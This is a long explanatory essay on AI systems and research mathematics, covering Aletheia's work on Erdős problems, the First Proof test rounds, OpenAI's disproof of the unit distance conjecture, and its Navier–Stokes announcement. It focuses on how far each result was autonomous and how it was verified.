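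The question in Problem 654 is whether, among any n points in the plane with no four on the same circle, at least one point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half the points on the vertical axis, at heights that are powers of 3 and their negatives, and half on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives. A circle can cross each axis at most twice, so any four of these points on a circle would have to be two from each axis. By a standard theorem about intersecting chords, a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible for the powers it used.

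The points on the horizontal axis come in mirror-image pairs, and both members of a pair are equally far from any given point on the vertical axis. So from that point, the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 distances. The other points on the vertical axis give fewer than n/2, so the total is less than 3n/4.

This fully answers the question on Bloom's site. Feng and colleagues still count it as partial, because Erdős elsewhere posed a version in which no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's points don't meet that condition. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong.

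Problem 1051 is the most interesting of the four. It concerns an increasing sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, ... that grows at least as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c greater than 1. Aletheia proved that the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + ... must be irrational. If the sum were a fraction p/q, the sequence would eventually have to grow roughly like L^(2ⁿ), with L greater than 1. The sum from the nth term onwards would then be about 1/L^(3·2ⁿ). But that remainder would also be a fraction whose denominator divides q times the product of the first n numbers, so it could not be smaller than roughly 1/L^(2·2ⁿ). For large n, these two estimates contradict each other. The proof uses classical ideas, but DeepMind's team did not think any earlier human argument had directly inspired it. It later led to a more general theorem, which people and AI proved together.

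DeepMind also gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, a simpler system built on the same underlying model, with about twice the computing per problem. Feng and colleagues report in their paper on Aletheia itself that Deep Think solved eight, including three of the four new ones. It failed on four of the five problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution, so Aletheia's scaffold may have helped more with finding papers than with finding proofs. The comparison is slightly unfair to Deep Think because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think could solve.

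### What people did

Most of the mathematicians who first read the 212 answers were not experts in the relevant fields. They worked quickly and narrowed the answers to 27. Specialists then studied these carefully and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

People also corrected and rewrote the solutions. For Problem 652, Aletheia relied on a theorem about points and curves, but it cited a 1992 version that nobody could find and got the exponents wrong. The team replaced it with the correct theorem from a 1998 paper, and the argument still worked.

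Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first answer to Problem 1051 and never agreed on whether to accept it. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step appealed vaguely to "standard comparison theorems". The published solution therefore comes from a different run, which DeepMind had made for another experiment. Feng and colleagues disclosed this and said they would release both outputs.

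Checking whether the solutions were new and whether they answered the right question was the longest and hardest job. At one point the team believed it had nine new results. That number fell as they searched further, again when they showed the solutions privately to other experts, and again after publication. Each reduction came from finding earlier work in the literature, not from mathematical errors. Jiang and colleagues' survey still gives an older count of five new solutions and eight old ones.

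Without any of this work, Aletheia would still have produced four new results, but they would have been mixed in with 208 other answers that it had also approved. It needed something better than its own checker to tell proofs from mistakes, though it did not need the rewriting or the small corrections to succeed. Lean could have checked the proofs for formally stated problems. But it would also have accepted the fifty answers to the wrong questions if the formal statements contained the same misreadings, so Aletheia needed help with interpretation as well. It needed the literature search only to know that a result was new, since earlier publication does not affect whether a proof is correct.

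The four results are autonomous in the sense that Aletheia supplied the mathematics. But people had to find the four, so "semi-autonomous", the word in the paper's title, is a fair description of the search as a whole.

### Rediscovery and recall

The other nine correct answers were not new. Feng and colleagues call five of them "literature identification", because Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution. They call the other four "independent rediscovery", because Aletheia wrote out a correct solution and people later found an earlier one.

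The word "independent" is hard to justify completely, because nobody can rule out from Aletheia's logs that it had absorbed these solutions in training. For Problem 397, for example, Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and then people using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found the same one. Somebody later noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one on a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The systems may have seen the test's solution in training, or the counterexample may just be easy to find, since the test was for high-school students.

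For judging what a system can do, whether it worked out a proof itself matters more than whether the result is new. If Aletheia solved Problem 1089 from scratch, that is no less impressive because of the 1981 remark. Novelty is useful evidence mainly because a system cannot copy a proof that nobody has written down. This evidence is weak even for the four new results, which Feng and colleagues think people may well have found years ago and not thought worth publishing.

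Other people were making the same mistakes. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Problem 333. They believed it was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already found that a solution existed, but DeepMind had not yet published its results.

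### Tao's wiki

Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. In early 2026 it credited AI with helping to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, according to Scientific American, mostly by searching the literature. Jiang and colleagues later counted the entries, using data up to 30 June 2026:

| Wiki category | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
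| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement, and no comparable result found in the literature |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement, but a comparable result turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement, with a comparable result known beforehand |
| Human-AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
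| Literature search | 77 | AI looked for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | A proof or result put into a formal language |

Two smaller categories cover rewriting and computation. The first three rows separate human help from earlier literature, which a single letter for autonomy does not do. But the categories only describe who did the work. The wiki lists partial, incorrect and unverified results as well as full solutions, so it would be wrong to say that AI alone solved 57 problems. The rows also overlap, and the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried without success.

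Some results are hard to classify. In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and knew of no earlier solution. Barreto, who also co-wrote the DeepMind study, stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The two friends had also learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. Price would paste each solution into a new chat to have it checked, and repeat this until one looked workable, a process that Aletheia's scaffold automates.

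The wiki is no longer updated, so it has no count for late 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to concentrate on other work. In August 2026 Bloom's database listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, but the solved total combines human and AI solutions.

The 2025 success rates are out of date too. Aletheia ran on a model from November 2025, and by January DeepMind had a substantially stronger one. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That team used only problems already stated in formal logic, so its rate is not directly comparable with Aletheia's 0.6%. The same month OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a far more important result than any of Aletheia's four.

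A newer collection makes recall easier to rule out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 especially interesting and difficult problems that were open in August 2026. People or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so they should not have been able to memorise these solutions. But their training data could still contain an old solution that everybody has overlooked.

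## First Proof: a test with rules set in advance

An open problem may have a forgotten solution somewhere in the literature. First Proof, a project started by eleven research mathematicians, avoids this by using problems that somebody has solved but whose solutions are not yet published. On 5 February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) released ten such problems along with encrypted answers. Anyone could try them until the end of 13 February, when the organisers would reveal the answers.

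### Ten unpublished answers

Most of the ten problems were lemmas from longer papers in progress. Each had come up in an organiser's research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which had never appeared online or in a talk. AI systems could search the internet freely because the proofs weren't there, which ruled out a repeat of GPT-5's ten Erdős "solutions". Results are also counted out of a fixed set of ten problems, and nobody can blame a failure on a problem being hopeless, since each has a short proof.

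However, each set works only once, because a later model may have read the answers in training after they go online. Sets are also hard to replace, since a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. Even the first use carried a small risk, because the organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. By their reading of the terms, Google would keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

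According to the project's website, a proof would count as a solution only if the AI produced it autonomously, without human input for "any mathematical idea or content" or human help in isolating the core of the problem. This rule is clearer than DeepMind's standard of an "essential" contribution. It would disqualify a proof if a person had merely suggested the right field of mathematics, a case that DeepMind's scale leaves open.

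But nobody enforced the rules. Participants ran their own systems, and Abouzaid and colleagues asked only that they "ideally" share a complete transcript. They had no grading scheme and said that the ten questions should not be considered a benchmark. In their own trials they gave each public model one attempt, without follow-up questions, and the models struggled with many of the problems. The researchers expected that the models would have given better answers in a conversation.

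### DeepMind's entry

DeepMind entered two versions of Aletheia, the agent it had used on the Erdős problems, each running on a different base model. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that no human intervened between question and answer. They pasted in the problem statements unmodified. They then used a fixed prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think, which has the same base model as one of the two versions, referee each answer and accept it, reject it or write out a corrected version. Deep Think rejected one answer to Problem 3 and rewrote two others. The team did not ask the system to clarify steps they couldn't follow.

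Both versions answered Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and gave no answer to the other four. By the experts' final grades, version A got four right. Version B got five right, counting Problem 8, on which the experts disagreed. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six correct answers.

No person contributed any mathematics to those six proofs, but Feng and colleagues admit that they used their own expertise to choose a preferred answer from the two versions. They also point out that picking the best of many attempts can give a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. The advantage is modest with two attempts, but it still means the claim is only that Aletheia produced a correct proof for six problems in at least one of two runs. Someone who used only one version would have got four or five correct proofs, along with one or two wrong answers that looked just as finished.

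Even the experts found it hard to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. DeepMind emailed its answers and its own provisional grades to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. It had marked both answers to Problem 7 as incorrect, one with a question mark, and version A's answer to Problem 8 as correct. On closer reading, version B's answer to Problem 7 turned out to be right and version A's answer to Problem 8 inadequate.

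Version A's mistake on Problem 7 was to claim that a space's Euler characteristic, a number that summarises its shape, must be even if the space has a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed. That argument needs the space to be finite in a certain sense, which the proof never established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which uses both proofs to test an AI checker, calls the error "highly concealed". To avoid distracting the checker, the researchers cut out a second argument before the test and stated an assumption that experts take for granted.

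On Problem 8, five of seven experts accepted version B's proof. The other two thought it lacked detail, but neither alleged an error. Most of the seven found parts of the proof sketchy, and they disagreed about whether a journal would accept it after minor revisions. DeepMind had chosen the experts, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google, so a sceptic could fairly count only the five unanimous problems. That would lower the score but not affect the case for autonomy, and DeepMind published the prompts and outputs for anyone to check.

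### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight, just after the deadline. It initially thought its proofs for Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct. The organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians soon convinced it that the proof for Problem 2 was wrong. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 20 February, still gave the other five "a high chance of being correct".

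According to the same post, OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

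Help with formatting hardly affects whether a proof counts as autonomous. Requests for clarification are harder to judge. Feng and colleagues think a proof could still count as autonomous after such a request, provided that the full transcript is public and observers agree that the request contained no mathematics. But they add that at this level only an expert knows which step to question. Suggesting a strategy is harder to reconcile with autonomy. The model may well have thought of the strategy itself on an earlier attempt, but somebody at OpenAI recognised that it was worth pursuing, which is strategic guidance. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reported that OpenAI "didn't feed the model proof strategies", which fits the company's later account only if giving the model its own strategies again doesn't count.

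In its post, OpenAI doesn't say which problems received which help, or how many attempts each one took. The prompts in the appendix it added to its proofs are examples meant to simulate the staff's interactions with the model, so they can't replace a transcript. The blog post *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, which is mostly a conversation with Gemini, quotes the appendix as saying that staff "orchestrated the model work manually". It also quotes a prompt template with a slot for an idea that the model should pursue, and concludes that people supplied the ideas. The template doesn't show this, because it comes from an automatic procedure that OpenAI tried after the deadline, and a model could have filled the slot.

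OpenAI expected the automatic procedure to do about as well as the manual one, which would mean the guidance had made little difference. But the official answers were public by then, so rerunning the same ten problems could not settle the question.

OpenAI was also still training the model that week. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that it could solve Problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it and solved at least three more as training went on. The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model.

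### Why five and six cannot be ranked

| Problem | Field | Aletheia, unguided, better of two | OpenAI's model, with some guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | No answer | Not among its five |
| 2 | Representation theory | Correct | Withdrawn |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | No answer | Not among its five |
| 4 | Roots of polynomials | No answer | Probably correct |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Correct | Probably correct |
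| 6 | Spectral graph theory | No answer | Probably correct |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Correct | Not among its five |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Correct, by 5 votes to 2 | Not among its five |
| 9 | Tensors | Correct | Probably correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct |

The two entries have only Problems 5, 9 and 10 in common. OpenAI leads on Problems 4 and 6. Problem 4 is about a way of combining two polynomials whose roots are all real. A quantity Φ measures how crowded a polynomial's roots are, and the question is whether 1/Φ for the combination is always at least the sum of 1/Φ for the two originals. Problem 6 is to determine whether every network contains a fairly large set of points with only weak connections among themselves, where "weak" is defined precisely in terms of matrices.

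Lee said that the team was particularly pleased about these two because many of its members knew the fields. OpenAI's staff were therefore unusually well placed to help on the problems that Aletheia missed. That could be a coincidence, and OpenAI did not report that they helped on either. The published record doesn't show whether the model would have solved all five problems by itself or only Problems 5, 9 and 10. If it would have solved only those three, Aletheia was well ahead. If it would have solved all five, the two systems were close, and OpenAI's could solve two problems that Aletheia missed.

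Human guidance can also substitute for computing power. Two DeepMind researchers, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, solved Problem 10 with the publicly available Gemini 3 Deep Think by generating several answers and having the model combine the best two. Their method was as efficient as the one Aletheia had found alone, and finding it took much less computing. Both efforts would count equally in a tally of solved problems, despite the difference in human help.

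Other entrants also had difficulty reaching answers without intervening. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, reported that they had "AI-solved" Problems 3 and 10, subject to an audit, and their first lesson was that one prompt isn't enough.

### The organisers run the tests

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found it hard in some cases to tell how much the AI had done by itself and how much had depended on mathematicians' guidance. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they therefore ran every test themselves. Entrants handed over code that called publicly available models. The organisers ran it on computers they had rented, gave it ten new problems and 24 hours, and did not interact with it further. They required logs of the tokens used and permission to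 publish the logs, code and answers. They did not limit spending, but they published what each system cost. The organisers themselves describe autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The results came out on 10 June:

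| System | Developer | Passed, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus and others | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 (estimate) |

ProofCouncil and UCLA's system are scaffolds built mainly around GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model that OpenAI entered with a single prompt, so comparing their results in the table gives some idea of what a scaffold adds. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept failing. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system passed six of the other nine problems, while the model alone passed four. UCLA's system passed the same five problems as the plain model and cost about 41 times as much. Princeton's team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer,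 and no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

Before the tests, the mathematicians who contributed the problems also wrote down what was new in their proofs and how hard the problems were, which later proved very useful for interpreting the results. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of his own published theorem about how short a Möbius band made of paper can be. He predicted that an AI would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct proof that didn't resemble his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument. One adapted parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels, without citing it.

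Problem 5 concerned an equation with random noise and had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks to solve. ProofCouncil found a correct proof by a different route and established a stronger intermediate result than they had. Nobody helped with this proof or the Möbius proofs, so both count as autonomous, but they are very different evidence of what an AI can invent. Keeping a solution unpublished stops a system from copying it, but the system can still adapt a closely related one.

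The organisers ran a public track with looser rules and separate problems. They asked participants in this track for a complete transcript, including all human involvement, and a record of the computing used, but did not verify either.

In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, again with no human input. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem received a correct answer from at least one of the five systems. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. Anthropic took part this time with a scaffold called Siege, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

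### What the rules settled

For the systems that took part in the later rounds, the rules established whether anyone had helped during the attempt, and did so more convincingly than a transcript would have. The organisers made the only official attempt and published the failures as well as the successes. An entrant who runs a system at home can publish an honest transcript of the fifth attempt without mentioning the first four.

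People still chose and worded the problems, and the wording can reveal a lot. A problem that begins "Prove that" shows which answer is right. On two second-round problems posed as yes-or-no questions, Momus spent its effort trying to prove the wrong answer. The first-round organisers also noted that identifying a lemma as the crucial step in a larger work takes significant effort. In the earlier example of the number theorist and her six-year reduction, First Proof would test the inequality she hands over, not the conjecture she began with.

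So a high score doesn't measure how likely a system is to solve research problems in general. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on its 68 open Erdős problems, also without human guidance and with a budget of $300 per problem, and the model solved 3%. Those problems were harder, nobody knew whether they had short proofs, and the model had to write its answers in Lean.

The method also needs somebody to have a proof already, so it cannot be used on famous unproved conjectures. Since the second round, the organisers have accepted only systems that run on publicly available models, a rule that would have excluded the unreleased model OpenAI used in February.

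## The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that one of its models had settled a famous open problem. First Proof cannot use problems of this kind as tests. The problem dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon, one of nine mathematicians who wrote a companion paper to the proof, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry has thought about this question.

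Placing n points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at distance one, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement with about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, where c is a constant, and conjectured that the only possible improvement was a larger constant. That exponent approaches 1 very slowly as n grows. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3). OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many n some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so Erdős's conjecture was false. The true growth rate is still unknown.

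### From a grid to a tower of number fields

Erdős's arrangement is also a square grid, but he counted pairs of points that are farther apart than neighbours. Suppose the grid has spacing 1. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, those distances become 1, which gives nearly 8n pairs at distance 1.

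The number 65 works well because of how it factorises in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i the square root of −1. Its prime factors 5 and 13 each split in two: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. With t suitable primes there are 2^t ways to choose the factors. But each extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger, which is why the exponent falls back towards 1.

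The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field contains all the fractions along with some roots of equations, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one element. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, each chosen prime splits into f pairs of factors, so t primes give 2^(tf) choices.

These factors are usually "ideals", and a product of ideals need not correspond to any number. However, ideals fall into a limited number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. Dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives a number of size exactly 1, which serves as a step of length one. There are at most H^f classes for some constant H, so if 2^t is larger than H, the number of steps grows exponentially with f.

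Each number in the field has f complex coordinates. The model took numbers with a fixed denominator whose coordinates all lie inside a disc of fixed size, and plotted only the first coordinate of each. A step has size 1 in every coordinate, so it moves the plotted point by one unit. The number of points grows at most exponentially with f, and the number of steps is also exponential in f. The average point is therefore one unit away from at least n^δ others, up to a constant factor, which is what the disproof needed.

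All of this requires fields of higher and higher degree in which H stays the same and the chosen primes keep splitting. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one below, in which H stays bounded. Other number theorists later showed how to make chosen primes split in every field of such a tower.

### What OpenAI gave the model

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper with the proof, includes the whole prompt, which an AI wrote. The prompt consists of a definition of the problem, the two acceptable answers (a proof of Erdős's bound or a disproof), and a warning that partial progress doesn't count. It includes no suggested method or field of mathematics.

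There is also no hint about which answer is right, and such a hint would have helped a lot. In the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Timothy Gowers tries to list the hints an expert would need to find the proof. The first is to look for a counterexample. That is one bit of information, but Gowers says it should count for more because most people thought the conjecture was true. He had thought about the problem a little himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

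The choice of problem is less well documented. OpenAI ran the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but didn't say how many there were or how many wrong answers the model gave, so we can't calculate its success rate on the collection. OpenAI did measure how often its models solve this particular problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it had verified the first proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, similarly complains that the result doesn't show us all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

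According to OpenAI, an AI grading system rated the proof correct with high confidence before anyone at the company studied it. Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) names Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had run the GPT-5 literature search, as the people who verified it. They also asked outside number theorists to check it, including Daniel Litt, who says he did not take long to convince himself. Aletheia's checker had been unreliable, however, so it is unclear how far to trust such a grader.

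### Why OpenAI called it a first

OpenAI described the result as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Aletheia had already produced autonomous results, but not on prominent problems. OpenAI also stressed that the model was general-purpose. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem, or given it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

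The outside mathematicians largely agreed. Gowers called the problem the first famous one, at least in his mathematical circles, that AI had solved without human intervention after receiving it. Litt called the result the first from autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. That would put the result at Level 3 on DeepMind's scale, above any autonomous result Feng and colleagues knew of in March.

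Gary Marcus was more sceptical. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026), he published an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that mathematicians had identified the counterexample within a long transcript of the model's reasoning and extracted the key parts. If so, people would have done much of the work. But OpenAI's paper reproduces the model's final answer word for word, before any grading or rewriting, and that answer is already a complete proof about three pages long. Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI had not released the original output, but this is true only of the raw reasoning, of which OpenAI published a rewritten summary.

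Bill Gasarch, who wrote the Computational Complexity post, wondered whether to call the proof "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" and chose "AI-generated" because he trusted the nine mathematicians. Several of his readers did not trust them, and one was certain that OpenAI had tried many prompts and adjusted the system after each failure. That reader offered no evidence, and OpenAI says the process was completely automated, but outsiders would need the full logs to settle the question.

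### What people changed

The nine mathematicians describe their version of the proof as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". The main differences are these:

| | The model's answer | What people did later |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | Degrees grow by powers of 3 | Used powers of 2, which are slightly simpler to write down |
| Primes | Many primes, each used once | Used one prime many times, an idea of Will Sawin's |
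| Exponent | 1 + δ, with no value for δ | Calculated δ as about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, then as 0.014 |
| Earlier work | Classical theorems, mostly by name | Added references and traced closely related ideas |

In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), the Princeton mathematician Sawin got the larger value by sharpening every step. Terence Tao's page *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists a further improvement to about 1.036, by people working with ChatGPT. The page also cites Sawin's finding that this method cannot go beyond about 1.243, so the method cannot close the gap to 4/3.

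The blogger vzocca gives people a bigger part in the proof, writing in *A Discovery by Accident?* that the model used only a weaker form of the tower construction and that the human authors supplied the stronger one. The first claim is right. The model made a finite number of primes split, by a method that Alon and colleagues describe as a weaker version of an argument by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which makes infinitely many primes split.

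The second half is misleading, because the stronger form had been in the literature since 2021 and the human authors cited it. The model's proof was also already complete without it. The proof requires 2^t to be larger than H, which grows as more primes go into building the tower. The model showed that t could grow roughly as the square of the number of those primes, which is fast enough. The stronger form would have allowed t to be arbitrarily large without this calculation, so Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle". Their own main proof doesn't need the stronger form either, since it uses only one splitting prime.

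### Luck, patience or ingenuity

vzocca accepts that the proof is correct and new but thinks it was mostly luck. On this view, the model combines fragments of its training data without any sense of whether the result is true. The same process that produces a false birthday for George Washington happened, this once, to produce a theorem. The model could not tell the difference, and people had to certify the proof afterwards.

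It is hard to see how a process with no grip on validity could have written this particular answer. The proof is a long chain of steps that depend on one another, and a serious mistake in almost any of them would have ruined it. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* also has the model testing many other constructions, including hypercubes, roots of unity and powers of (3 + 4i)/5, and working out why each does no better than Erdős's grid. Only then does it decide that number fields "deserve a closer look". vzocca replies that such models produce coherent-looking text whether or not they are right. That would be a good reply if the reasoning only looked coherent, but the reasons it gives for rejecting these constructions are sound. (The summary is a rewritten one, so it may be tidier than the original.)

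vzocca is on firmer ground about the missing denominator. One correct proof in ten attempts and one in ten thousand would have led to the same announcement. The companion paper says the model generated the proof "in one shot", and vzocca admits that this is the hardest fact for the luck theory. But one shot only means that nobody assembled the proof from pieces. It doesn't tell us how many other shots there were.

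The mathematicians who studied the proof mostly credit the model with more than luck, though they disagree about how much more. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, emphasises patience and breadth. To find this proof, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think number fields worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to complete the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

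A proof can be hard to find even when its ingredients are known. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and use more and more primes. Every field then gives the same bound as the grid, so there is no sign that changing fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "very scary" and likely to fail. The Mathematical Association of America remarked in a column that a graduate student who had done what the AI did would now be a celebrity.

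A more precise comparison could use Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty, which is how much an expert needs to be told before being able to reconstruct it. Here the first hint is to look for a counterexample, the second is to generalise Erdős's construction, and the third, from Sawin, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. More hints might be necessary, but Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's 2011 breakthrough on a related Erdős problem. He first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than expected. Within six months, as Williams recounts, AI had helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

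### Help that comes after the proof

Bloom is right that people played a vital part by discussing, digesting and improving the proof, and they deserve credit. But he also says that the model's original proof was "completely valid", and work done on a finished proof can't have helped the model find it. Sawin's idea of using a single prime would have been strategic guidance if he had put it in the prompt. He had it after reading the proof, so it has no bearing on what the model could do alone.

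Help that comes after the model's first answer can still count against autonomy, though, because that answer may not yet be a proof. If Litt had found a gap and somebody at OpenAI had repaired it, or had told the model where to look, that would have counted in the same way as a hint at the start. The word-for-word answer in OpenAI's paper is valuable evidence because it lets readers check that the argument was complete before anyone edited it, which they could not have done from the polished version.

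Improvements to the theorem need a separate label. The original disproof remains autonomous, but the bound with exponent 1.014 is an assisted result because the model produced the construction and Sawin produced the sharper estimates.

The AI also helped the mathematicians. Wood believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to ask. After the announcement, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a bit, and he said that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible".

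## Navier–Stokes and the claim of "very little human input"

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. It is one of seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI had started work a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The company later realised that the rumour was about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had spent a year on closely related problems. Before the announcement, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge that the company's proof had taken "very little human input". Buckmaster then learned that a whole team had worked on the proof, and he published an account of what he had heard.

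### The force in the equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that nothing can compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, Δu is the effect of viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. Without Δu they become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

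The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Versions A (for all of space) and B (for flows that repeat in every direction) say that a smooth flow stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D say that some flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C could therefore both be true, if flows always stay smooth without an outside force but some smooth force can make one break down.

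OpenAI's agents proved statements C and D of the official Navier–Stokes problem, which allow an external force on the fluid. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down, because they assume it makes no difference. It predicts that some of them will say the agents found a loophole.

If f could be anything, the problem would be trivial. One could take any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever is left over. The equation would then hold, but f would normally become infinite too. The difficulty is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

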